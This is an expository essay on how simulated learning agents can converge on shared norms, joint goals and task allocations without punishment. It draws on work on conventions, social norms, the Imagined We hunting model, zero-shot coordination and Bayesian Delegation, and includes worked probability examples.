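# How Learning Agents Can Come to Share Norms Without Punishment

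## Norms, conventions and the usual role of punishment

A social norm is a rule that the members of a group share and that sorts their behaviour into compliant and violating. Many such rules are unwritten, and social scientists have mostly used punishment to explain why people follow them. Whether a group could reach common rules without punishment is easier to study in a small simulated world than in a real community. In one example, three computer programs, called agents, share an orchard without having been told any rules. Each agent gains 1 point for every apple it eats and loses 0.01 points for every action it takes. Apples grow back faster near other apples, so an agent that strips a patch bare slows its recovery. A river beside the trees gets dirtier over time, which also slows regrowth, but any agent can clean it. Coloured ground marks out a territory for each agent, but nothing stops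 the others from entering.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated this orchard in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. They propose that each agent assumes some common set of rules exists, infers it from what the others do, and complies with what it infers. Many rules are possible. For example, the agents might leave apples alone on one another's ground, one agent might clean the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty, and another might pay the cleaner in apples. The norms that a group holds at one time make up its normative system. A norm does not have to be useful or enforced to meet the definition.

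### Conventions

Some rules are easy to keep once a group has them. Suppose A and B want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's, and neither cares which. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which the players can do well in more than one way, but only if their choices fit together. Both cells with payoffs of 1, 1 are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their choice if the other doesn't.

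The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on such games in 1969. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold:

1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it too.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
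4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that all conform to some rival regularity R′, provided that at least all but one did.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions perpetuate themselves because of clause 4 and are arbitrary because of clause 5. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked just as well. In short, a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and each member prefers to follow it as long as the others do.

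Critics have attacked nearly every part of this definition. Tyler Burge's objection matters most for agents that learn, because he denied that the parties to a convention need to know of any alternative. An isolated people might believe theirs is the only possible language and still speak it by convention.

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) gives greetings as an example of a convention that people do not enforce by punishment. If everyone else shakes hands, a person who bows causes confusion and looks uncouth. The others lose nothing they would notice, so they do not punish the person who bows, whose only loss comes from failing to match them. Lewis, however, expected people to reproach or distrust anyone who broke a convention, and thought conventions would tend to become norms for that reason. Margaret Gilbert replied that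 this shows only a tendency, and that rational agents could in theory keep a convention going without trying to enforce it.

### Social dilemmas

The river is a different matter. Reduce the orchard to two agents, each of which can clean or leave the cleaning to the other.

| | Other cleans | Other leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Self cleans** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Self leaves it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from the prisoner's dilemma in Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006). If the other agent cleans, leaving it pays 4 against 3. If the other does not, leaving it pays 1 against 0. Each agent therefore does better by leaving the river alone, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 where they could have had 3. A situation of this shape, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. Bicchieri gives pollution and energy conservation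 as everyday examples. (Whether the simulated orchard has exactly these payoffs depends on how much a cleaner's own harvest gains from clean water. With only three agents, that share could be large.)

The two tables differ in how an expectation affects an agent's choice. If A expects B at Luigi's, A has a reason to go to Luigi's. If an agent expects the other to clean, it has no such reason to clean, because it can collect the payoff of 4 by not cleaning. Agreeing on the rule, and even trusting the others to keep it, does not reduce the temptation not to clean.

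Bicchieri designed her account of social norms for this second kind of situation. In *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, which is the person's belief that enough others follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, which is her belief that enough others think she ought to follow it. The definition covers both people for whom this second belief must include the possibility of sanctions and people for whom it need not. The preference is conditional, which separates a norm from a private habit such as brushing one's teeth, which people keep up whatever their neighbours do.

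Bicchieri holds that where a norm of cooperation exists and the expectations are in place, a norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, mutual defection second, exploiting a cooperator third, and being exploited least. These preferences turn the river example into a coordination game with two equilibria, one where everyone cleans and one where nobody does. Bicchieri's explanations of why exploitation drops from first place to third are not entirely consistent. In 2006, she wrote that accepting other people's expectations as reasonable can be enough for some people. The 2014 essay attributes the lower payoff to sanctions.

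### Why punishment is the standard answer

Punishment is appealing because it can remove the dilemma by changing the payoffs. Suppose someone fines an agent 2 points for leaving the river dirty. The payoffs for leaving it dirty fall from 4 to 2 and from 1 to −1, so cleaning has the higher payoff in both columns. Any fine above 1 point would have this effect, even if no one cared about the river or the rule.

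Many theorists went further and defined norms partly by punishment. Robert Axelrod holds that a norm exists where people behave in a regular way and are punished when they don't. James Coleman holds that a norm coincides with a set of sanctions. Bicchieri finds the same view across the social sciences, where a norm is defined as behaviour that a group approves or disapproves of and backs with sanctions.

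The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) collects the objections. Punishing violators usually has some downside for the punisher, so everyone wants it done but would rather somebody else did it, which creates a second dilemma on top of the original one. Axelrod's remedy was a "meta-norm" requiring people to punish violators, but then someone has to enforce the meta-norm. People also follow norms when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, which fear of punishment cannot explain. Anthropologists have described norms that carry no sanctions.

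These objections are evidence that punishment isn't the whole explanation for norms, but they are much weaker evidence that norms can start without it. According to the same encyclopedia entry, sanctions may matter while a norm is forming, even if other mechanisms sustain it afterwards. The entry also reports an experiment by Reuben and Riedl in which every group without a means of punishment slid towards free riding. The open question is therefore mainly whether norms can form without punishment.

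### What counts as enforcement

Enforcement, or sanctioning, means acts by others that leave someone worse off for violating a norm. Fines and physical attacks are clear examples. In Melting Pot, the collection of simulated worlds that supplied the parts for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, agents can be equipped with a beam that zaps other agents. People usually use milder means, such as the gossip, open censure, ostracism and dishonour listed in *The Rules We Live By*. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term just as broadly to artificial agents. It says that norms emerging among such agents become established through informal enforcement, which includes damage to reputation as well as direct punishment.

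Reputation counts as enforcement when it changes how others treat the violator, as when employers blacklist someone. An agent that sees a breach and only revises its beliefs about what the rules are is not enforcing anything, even if its later behaviour changes. Exclusion also counts as enforcement, whatever the motive. A group that shuts out a thief only to protect its own apples still makes stealing less worthwhile.

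It is harder to say whether refusing to cooperate with a defector counts as punishment. Robert Sugden has argued that "tit-for-tat", the strategy of cooperating for as long as the other player does, could arise as a convention when two parties meet repeatedly. No one fines the defector, but the defector loses the benefit of future cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such behaviour is hard to interpret from outside. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting is both the offence and the penalty for it, so an observer who sees one agent leave the river dirty cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule or responding to a breach. It seems best to count a refusal as enforcement when an agent directs it at a particular defector because of what that defector did. By that definition, cooperation that rests on tit-for-tat involves punishment. An agent that stops cleaning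 because it no longer believes in a cleaning norm is not enforcing the norm, although with only two players an observer may be unable to tell the difference.

Guilt and shame fall outside the definition because they involve no action by anyone else, though Bicchieri calls them internal sanctions. The disagreement matters in practice because a programmer can give an agent something like guilt by writing a penalty for violations into the agent's own reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did this. Their agents don't punish one another, but an agent that breaks a rule it believes in still gets less reward.

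### Two questions, and a language for them

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan observe that punishment gives agents both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. Without punishment, something else must explain how agents come to agree on what the rules are and why they obey them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these the epistemic and motivational aspects of norm learning.

Knowing what a norm requires is different from being motivated to follow it. In a 1972 study, Turnbull described how the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. They knew the norm of reciprocity but avoided owing anything under it. A visitor to a foreign country may be willing to respect every local rule about staring and touching but not know what the rules are. The river raises both problems, while the restaurant game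 raises only the problem of knowing what to do, since A and B each want to go to the meeting place once they know where it is.

A few lines of notation keep the two questions apart. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act step by step in a changing environment, each with its own reward. For three agents, its core is the rule by which the environment changes:

T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, a₃)

This is the probability that the state of the world moves from s to s′ when the agents take the actions a₁, a₂ and a₃. In the orchard, the state includes where the agents and apples are and how dirty the river is. The reward expresses what an agent wants as a number:

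Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′)

Agent i receives this amount when it takes action aᵢ and the world moves from s to s′. A norm can then be a function that maps an agent's history of behaviour to 0 for compliance or 1 for violation.

An agent that does not know the norms can hold beliefs about them and revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(N | a) ∝ P(a | N) × P(N)

Here P(N) is the prior, the probability that the agent gives to a norm N before it sees action a, and P(N | a) is the posterior, the probability after it sees a. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The agent calculates the right-hand side for each possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an agent gives the norm "take no apples from another's territory" a prior of 0.05, then sees a neighbour walk past a ripe apple in another agent's territory. If this is 80% likely when the norm holds and 20% likely when it does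 not, the posterior is about 0.17. After five independent sightings of this kind, it is 0.98.

Where do the 80% and the 20% come from? Inverse planning supplies them. Ordinary planning starts from goals and rules and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and asks which goals or rules would make it sensible. One common form is:

P(a | s, N) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; N))

Q is the total reward that a planner that follows N can expect after taking action a in state s. The exponential function makes better actions more likely but still allows for mistakes. An agent that likes apples and faces no rule should take a ripe one. If it walks past instead, it seems to act against its own interest, and a norm would explain why.

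In these terms, the content of a norm is a matter of each agent's beliefs, P(N), and the motive to follow it is a matter of rewards. An agent could become certain that its neighbours never take apples from foreign ground and still take them itself, unless its reward gave it a reason to stop. Forming the beliefs is also difficult when all three agents start out ignorant, because no agent follows a rule that the others could infer from its behaviour. In the example, the neighbour already knew the norm, so its behaviour carried information about it.

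## Converging on a joint goal without communication

No agent in the orchard starts with a rule that the others could learn. A group choosing a goal can face a simpler version of this problem. Suppose two wolves come upon two equally good sheep, A and B. It takes both wolves to catch one sheep, and they cannot communicate. As in the restaurant game, neither wolf initially has any reason to expect the other to choose A rather than B.

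*Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (Tang, Stacy and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated hunters that converge on a joint goal by watching each other move. The model is based on joint intentionality, the capacity to pursue a goal as "ours", with each partner planning from the group's standpoint. Philosophers have argued for decades about what that capacity involves.

### Two accounts of acting together

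The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* takes an example from John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, a dance troupe makes the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle attributed the difference to people's intentions.

Margaret Gilbert gives the example of Jack and Sue walking together. If Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, which she would not be if they merely happened to be on the same street. Gilbert explains this right by a joint commitment, in which two or more people commit themselves to a goal "as a body". The commitment begins once each of them has openly expressed readiness and ends only when all of them agree to end it, so Jack needs Sue's consent to drop the walk, though he could drop a private plan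 on his own. Because a rebuke is a mild form of enforcement, every partner on Gilbert's account has the standing to enforce the joint goal, even if nobody ever needs to.

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman tries to explain shared intention without this special kind of commitment. He builds it from the ordinary intentions with which one person plans a trip or a garden. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they both go, and that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together. Two people who intend to paint a house, one all green and the other all purple, do not yet share an intention to paint it. Each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's, and all of this is largely common knowledge between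 them. Bratman argues that these conditions are enough for acting together, though perhaps not necessary.

Bratman and Gilbert disagree most sharply about obligation. Bratman thinks a traveller who knowingly fails to board the plane is irrational, but has wronged the other traveller only if something further, such as an exchange of promises, created a duty. His example is a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village. They are plainly acting together, but the pillager can hardly have a moral claim to the plunderer's best efforts. Gilbert replies that the obligation is a special, non-moral kind and exists even when one partner has coerced the other into joining. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she makes obligation one of three tests that an account of shared intention should pass, and argues that all three cause trouble for accounts built from personal intentions.

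Many philosophers find Gilbert's claim that nobody may withdraw alone implausible. Critics also say her account is circular, because exchanging expressions of readiness already looks like something people do together. David Velleman raised a problem that bears on Bratman's view: to intend something is to settle that it will happen, and one person cannot settle what two people will do. Bratman answers that a person can intend a joint action if she can reasonably predict that her partner will go along with it.

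Gilbert's commitment requires the wolves to express readiness, and Bratman's intentions require each wolf to predict the other. This leaves open how a pair with no shared goal acquires one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how such a structure of intentions gets established is a central problem that researchers are still working on.

### Children and chimpanzees

Psychologists use a looser notion of joint intentionality, which they can test in children too young to explain their intentions. Carpenter (2009) defines shared intentionality as the skills and motivation to share psychological states, such as goals, with others. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, argue that it distinguishes human children from chimpanzees. A chimpanzee in a group hunt may pursue its own goal and react to what the others do. The paper defines collaboration as requiring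 partners to form a joint goal, all commit to it, and know together that they are committed.

The main test of a joint goal is how one partner responds when the other stops. In experiments by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello in 2006, an adult worked on tasks with children aged 18 and 24 months and with three young human-raised chimpanzees, then quit at a set point. Children of both ages tried to bring the adult back, whereas the chimpanzees never did and mostly tried to solve the task alone. Some children who had got a toy out of the apparatus put it back so that the activity could start again.

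A child who tugs at an adult's sleeve when the adult stops playing might only want a useful helper back. Gräfenhain and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying whether the adult had first agreed to play together or had simply joined in. When the adult stopped, three-year-olds reacted more often if there had been an agreement, but two-year-olds reacted about equally in both cases. A sense of being owed something therefore seems to develop later than the wish to keep a partner. Hamann and colleagues found in 2012 that three-year-olds who had received their own reward early kept working until their partner had received one too.

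Tomasello and Carpenter extend the argument from goals to norms. In one study they describe, an adult showed two- and three-year-olds a new activity called "daxing", and a puppet then did it wrong. Almost all the children protested to some degree, and many told the puppet what it should be doing. Tomasello and Carpenter conclude that only creatures with shared intentionality can create social norms. The study shows that children quickly treat a demonstration as a rule for everyone, but the children also enforced the rule by correcting the puppet. The contrast with other apes is less secure, because three chimpanzees are a small sample and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, collects findings that conflict with the wider theory.

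### The Imagined We

If the wolves tried to settle on a sheep by predicting each other, each would have to predict what the other predicts it will do, and so on without end. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a way to avoid this regress, in which each participant asks what "we" should do, as if the pair were one agent.

Tang, Stacy and colleagues turned this question into a calculation with their Imagined We model. Each wolf supposes that a single mind controls both wolves, as a person controls two hands, and tries to infer what that mind wants. No such mind exists, and each agent has its own version of it. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) therefore calls the "We" "individually imagined". In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), each agent asks itself, "What is it that we want, that best explains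 our actions so far?"

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, set out the procedure in detail. At every time step, each hunter does the following:

1. It samples a goal. The hunter holds a probability for each animal's being "our" target, and draws one target at random according to those probabilities.
2. It plans for everyone. Taking the sampled target as given, it works out how all the hunters should move, as one controller would. It then carries out its own part of the plan and expects the others to carry out theirs.
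3. It observes what every hunter actually did, itself included.
4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts again.

For two wolves in state s, which take the actions a₁ and a₂, the update is:

P(g | s, a₁, a₂) ∝ P(a₁, a₂ | s, g) × P(g)

Here g is a possible joint goal, such as "catch A". The hunter applies inverse planning to the pair as if it were a single agent. The likelihood P(a₁, a₂ | s, g) comes from the same joint plan that the hunter uses to choose its own move. In the 2022 version, the hunters had learned that plan by trial and error in a world with only one target. Bayesian Delegation, a model of cooks who infer which task each partner has taken on, also uses an imaginary central planner.

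### How two wolves come to agree

In the example with two wolves, each sheep starts with a probability of 0.5 of being the goal. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each wolf can only step towards A or towards B. It steps towards the goal with probability 2/3 and towards the other sheep with probability 1/3, so a step towards either sheep is twice as likely when that sheep is the goal.

If both wolves step towards A, each step doubles the odds in favour of A, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and the belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Two more steps towards A take the odds to 16:1 and the belief to 0.94. If one wolf steps towards A and the other towards B, the steps cancel and the belief stays at 0.5.

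Both wolves see the same moves and apply the same rule, so in this example their beliefs are always equal. Only their random draws differ. What gets them away from 0.5 is luck, since on average they step the same way half the time. The chance of five split rounds in a row is about 3%. Once they have stepped the same way, the belief changes what they are likely to do next:

| Belief in A | Both step towards A | One steps each way | Both step towards B |
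|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 46% | 12% |

When the belief in A is 0.8, for example, a wolf samples A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. It steps towards A with a probability of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and both wolves do so with a probability of 0.36. A small lead for A makes moves towards A more likely, and those moves increase the lead. The lead can still disappear, but once the belief reaches 0.94, the chance that it ever falls back to 0.5 is only about 11%.

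The wolves have no joint goal when they begin, so they are not inferring an existing fact, as a detective does when working out which of two suspects committed a crime. Each wolf treats the result of a random draw, even its own, as evidence about what "we" want. Taken literally, their assumption that one mind with one goal produced the first moves is false. But because both wolves act on what they infer, the inference creates a joint goal, and they end up pursuing the same sheep. If the first few draws had gone the other way, the wolves would have become equally certain about B.

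*Interactive inference* (2022) presents a related model that covers both kinds of case. Its two agents also form beliefs about a joint goal by watching each other, and they choose movements that make their intentions easy to read. An agent that knows the true goal will even take a less efficient path to make the goal clear to its partner. The wolves have no such leader, and they do not move in order to signal.

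### Three tests of the model

Real hunters would have more than two options and would see one another imperfectly. Tang, Stacy and colleagues studied such difficulties in three simulated experiments using a cooperative hunting task, with 200 trials per condition.

In one experiment, having 2, 4 or 8 sheep made no significant difference. With eight equally likely sheep, two wolves that sample independently pick the same one only one time in eight, so the feedback seems to be strong enough to make up for a much worse start. This doesn't prove that the number of sheep has no effect.

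Another experiment gave each wolf only an approximate model of its partner by limiting how many different actions it could perceive. Wolves that perceived five actions did as well as those that perceived nine, but wolves that perceived only three or two did worse. The update rule suggests that they did worse because they could barely tell a step towards one sheep from a step towards another. To such a wolf, the step is almost equally likely under either goal, so its beliefs hardly change.

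The remaining experiment added noise to what the wolves saw. Two wolves that see different things can form different beliefs. Only extreme noise hurt performance. A wolf that misreads one step gets new evidence at the next, and its partner's later moves usually point to the same goal as before.

### Comparisons with people

These results show that the procedure works among agents that all use it. The 2022 study tested whether people do anything similar, with three hunters instead of two. Thirty-three students in eleven groups used game controllers to chase one, two or four computer-controlled stags. The stags were faster than the hunters, who therefore had to work together. The students could see only coloured circles moving on a screen, and all three in a group earned a point whenever any of them touched a stag.

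Tang and colleagues ran the same task with Imagined We agents and with a baseline called Reward Sharing. The baseline agents had learned by trial and error to maximise the group's points, and had no representation of a joint goal. Their scores fell steadily as the number of stags rose, even though they had trained separately for each number. The Imagined We agents' scores did not change significantly. The students did better with four stags than with one or two.

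The students also made the most sustained contact with the stags, followed by the Imagined We agents. Sustained contact is closer to cornering an animal than to brushing against it. The results are less clear on whether teammates went for the same stag. With two stags, the Reward Sharing teams spread their touches most evenly between the animals, as the theory predicts. With four, they reportedly had the least spread of the three groups, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they were less consistent. The wording may be a mistake, but this measure is weaker support than the scores.

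In a further test, the researchers took recordings of the students' games and replaced one student with an artificial hunter. Teams with an Imagined We hunter distributed their touches more like the original human teams than teams with a Reward Sharing hunter did. The recorded students could not react to their new partner, so this tested only one side of cooperation. In a later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), people and artificial hunters played together live. Teams that mixed people with Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, whereas adding Reward Sharing hunters made teams worse.

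The project page for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* describes games in which hunters converge on a shared target or fail to. In one, the blue hunter at first infers a different target than the red and green hunters do, but after a while all three settle on the same animal and catch it. In another, two people begin by chasing the same prey while a Reward Sharing hunter chases a different one. One of the people eventually gives up on the shared target, and the three end up each chasing a different animal.

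The simulations are evidence that agents can reach a joint goal without communication or punishment, a claim that does not depend on how human minds work. They are weaker evidence that people hunt together by imagining a "we", because the comparison was with only one learning method, and another might do better without any joint goal. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) points to birds and other small-brained animals that divide roles in a hunt, which casts doubt on the idea that such hunting needs sophisticated reasoning about other minds. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, also challenge standard views of joint agency's role in the evolution of cooperation.

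### What the wolves do not have to solve

The original experiments had only two hunters. The process still worked with three, but the Imagined We agents always treat the whole team as one unit with one target, so they cannot split up to chase different stags. The students may have noticed when two hunters had a stag under control and sent the third after another, which would help explain why extra stags raised their scores.

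The model also takes cooperation for granted. Every hunter assumes from the start that there is a joint goal. Gilbert's partners have to express their readiness to commit, but Tang and colleagues build that readiness into every hunter. Commitment here means that beliefs settle on one target and stay there, and it carries none of the rights that Sue has over Jack. If a wolf's beliefs shift to the other sheep, it changes course, and its partner treats the change as new evidence, not as grounds for complaint. Commitment in Gilbert's sense might give an agent a motive to carry on when its own interests conflict with doing so, but the hunters in this model don't need such a motive.

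That is because all the hunters receive the same reward. A wolf cannot gain by letting its partner do the running, since anything that makes a catch less likely reduces the expected reward of both equally. The hunt is therefore much more like the restaurant game than the dirty river. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan later replaced the unknown joint goal with an unknown set of rules. Beliefs converge in the same way, but this change does not give agents the motive to cooperate that a social dilemma requires.

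## Cooperating with strangers

The hunters in the Imagined We model all reason in the same way and have only one job at a time, whereas real partners may reason differently and most jobs have several parts to divide up. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with partners an agent has never trained with and has no prior agreement with.

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) sets cooperation with strangers as a challenge for AI researchers. It describes a cyclist who falls badly in a park in a foreign country. Several passers-by rush over. They need to call an ambulance, check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. They all want the same outcome, so nobody is tempted to defect, and they only have to work out who does what.

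Organised teams settle such questions beforehand. In RoboCup, a robot football competition, programmers build "locker room agreements" into all their players before the match. A person who joins a pick-up game in the park has no such agreement and must fit in by watching. Stone and colleagues therefore proposed a test that scores a single agent. The tester draws a competent team from a pool, replaces a random member with the candidate and records how well the team does, then repeats this with a rival candidate in the same place. The teammates are left unchanged because they may be old programs that nobody can modify.

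### Why training together is not enough

Agents that train together can coordinate almost perfectly and still fail with new partners. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time. Another pair probably settles on a different one, so two players from different pairs will usually score nothing together.

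Each pair's convention is useless to an outsider. Two strangers do better by pulling the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out. Choosing at random among the other nine earns them about 0.11 points on average. Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, leads players to the 0.9 lever. It randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each player, so they no longer benefit from habits based on arbitrary labels.

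"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" studies players that have no time to learn about each other, but can each assume that the other's designer prepared it for meeting strangers. Ad hoc teamwork lets players learn during the encounter and doesn't assume that the partner was prepared this way. Later papers often use the two terms loosely. Other-Play, the paper's training method, works best when both designers use it, which makes it a convention among designers.

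Even then, cooperation with strangers works only partly. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives results for three-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which discourages arbitrary conventions, scored 20.52 with their training partners and 20.41 with agents from separate runs. Discouraging these conventions lowered scores by about three points with familiar partners and raised them by about three with unfamiliar ones.

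### Bayesian Delegation

An agent can try to work out what its partner is doing while they work, instead of avoiding conventions. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built agents that do this in small simulated kitchens modelled on the video game Overcooked. To make a salad, two cooks must chop a tomato, chop a lettuce, combine them on a plate and deliver it. Each sub-task means bringing two things together, and some cannot start until others are finished. Both cooks receive the same reward and can see the whole kitchen, but they cannot communicate.

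Their method, Bayesian Delegation, has each cook keep beliefs about allocations. An allocation assigns every cook, itself included, to a sub-task. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four: the cooks can split the work in two ways, or both can chop the tomato, or both can chop the lettuce. After a history H of states and actions, the probability of an allocation is:

P(allocation | H) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, allocation)

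Here aₜ stands for what all the cooks did at step t, and ∏ₜ means that the cook multiplies the probabilities for every step so far. The probability of one step comes from inverse planning:

P(aₜ | sₜ, allocation) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(β × Q(sₜ, aᵢ; taskᵢ))

As before, Q is the expected future reward, here for cook i working on its assigned sub-task. The formula is a soft-max, and β measures how reliably a cook expects the others to choose their best action. At β = 0, the cook treats their behaviour as random and learns nothing from it.

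Suppose cook 1 steps towards the tomato and cook 2 towards the lettuce, twice in a row. To keep the calculation short, assume that all four allocations start equally likely, each cook has only two possible moves, the right move is worth 1 point more than the wrong one, and β is 1.

| Cook 1's task | Cook 2's task | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Lettuce | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
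| Tomato | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lettuce | Lettuce | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lettuce | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

With β = 3, the correct allocation would reach 0.91 after a single step.

The real cooks start from unequal probabilities. They give zero to any allocation that includes a sub-task nobody can start yet, and more weight to allocations whose sub-tasks are quicker to finish. They reset these priors whenever a sub-task ends or a new one becomes possible. Each cook judges the pair's movements as a bystander would, ignoring its own private intentions. This keeps the cooks' beliefs similar, but they still differ somewhat because each cook estimates Q separately and with some randomness.

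At every step, each cook picks the most probable allocation, whereas the Imagined We hunters draw a target at random. How it then plans depends on whether that allocation gives it a sub-task of its own:

- If the cooks have different sub-tasks, it predicts how the other will move, on the simplifying assumption that the other plans as if everyone else stood still. It then chooses its own best response, which mostly means getting its job done without blocking the way.
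- If they share a sub-task, it makes a joint plan for both of them, as the Imagined We hunters do.

Joint planning lets a cook put a tomato on a counter for a partner who has the knife but cannot reach the tomatoes. The best joint plan includes passing food, so the cooks don't need a rule about it.

### What happened in the kitchens

Wang and colleagues tested Bayesian Delegation in nine combinations of three kitchens and three recipes, with 20 random seeds. They compared it with four simpler kinds of cook, each working with copies of itself. A run ended when the cooks delivered the dish or after 100 steps.

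| Type of cook | How it differs | Average steps, two cooks | Average steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Never updates its priors | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | Does whatever it can finish soonest and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

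Bayesian Delegation took about half as many steps as the greedy cooks and did no worse with a third cook in the kitchen. With two cooks, it saved only about two steps over Fixed Beliefs, in which cooks didn't learn from their partner's behaviour, while sensible priors saved about fifteen. Much of the coordination therefore came from the cooks starting with the same assumptions about which jobs were worth doing. Learning mattered more with three cooks, and in the hardest setting, where a full-length counter separated the cooks and they could put the salad together in three different orders. Neither cook could finish alone, so they had to converge on one order. Cooks that didn't learn often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

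The researchers then paired different types of cook that had no experience of each other. A greedy cook took 71.1 steps with another greedy cook but 58.9 with a Bayesian Delegation partner. Averaged over all unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps, Uniform Priors 48.8 and Fixed Beliefs 50.0, against more than 62 for the other two types. The difference between the top two is too small to rank them, but all three types that can consider sharing a sub-task did much better than the two that can't. Every type worked from the same list of sub-tasks, so even unfamiliar partners had a fair amount in common.

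In a last experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two cooks at work and rated how likely each cook was to be doing each sub-task. In one scene, a cook moves to put a tomato on the counter, either to plate it or to make room to chop the lettuce. After a few more steps, plating becomes the more likely explanation. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched people's average ratings better than the four alternatives' did, even though it had not been trained on human data. Because the participants watched and did not cook with anyone, this is evidence about how people interpret cooperation as observers.

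### Too many cooks

Wang and colleagues expect the method to struggle in larger groups, where they think agents will have to rely on hierarchies, norms and conventions for much of their coordination. The growth in possible allocations supports their view. If each cook can take any one of the sub-tasks, two cooks and two sub-tasks give 4 allocations, but ten cooks and five sub-tasks give almost 10 million. A rule such as "whoever stands nearest the knife does the chopping" would rule out most of these before anyone moved.

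Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, had already modelled how a pair might turn a successful joint plan into such a rule. Each agent's reward has two parts:

Rᵢ(s) = R_individual(s) + R_norm(s), where R_norm(s) = θ · Φ(s)

Φ(s) lists features of the situation, such as whether an agent is on the right-hand side of the road. The weights θ represent how much the group favours or avoids each feature, so "drive on the right" becomes a positive weight on being on the right. Each agent infers the weights that best explain the pair's past actions, as if a single agent had controlled both of them. It then plans with those weights and expects its partner to do the same.

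The test takes place in a hallway on a grid five squares long and three wide. Two players start at opposite ends, each standing on the other's goal, and win a bonus only if they reach their own goals at the same moment. If both walk straight down the middle, they collide, so they must pass on different rows.

Suppose player 1 has just passed along the middle and player 2 along the top. If each player only predicts the other's move and responds to it, each will expect the other to repeat its choice. Player 1 then finds the middle and the bottom equally good, and player 2 finds the top and the bottom equally good. If each chooses by coin toss, a quarter of the time they repeat the plan that worked, and a quarter of the time they collide on the bottom row. The other half of the time, they get past each other a new way. Players who infer a norm from the first success keep following that norm.

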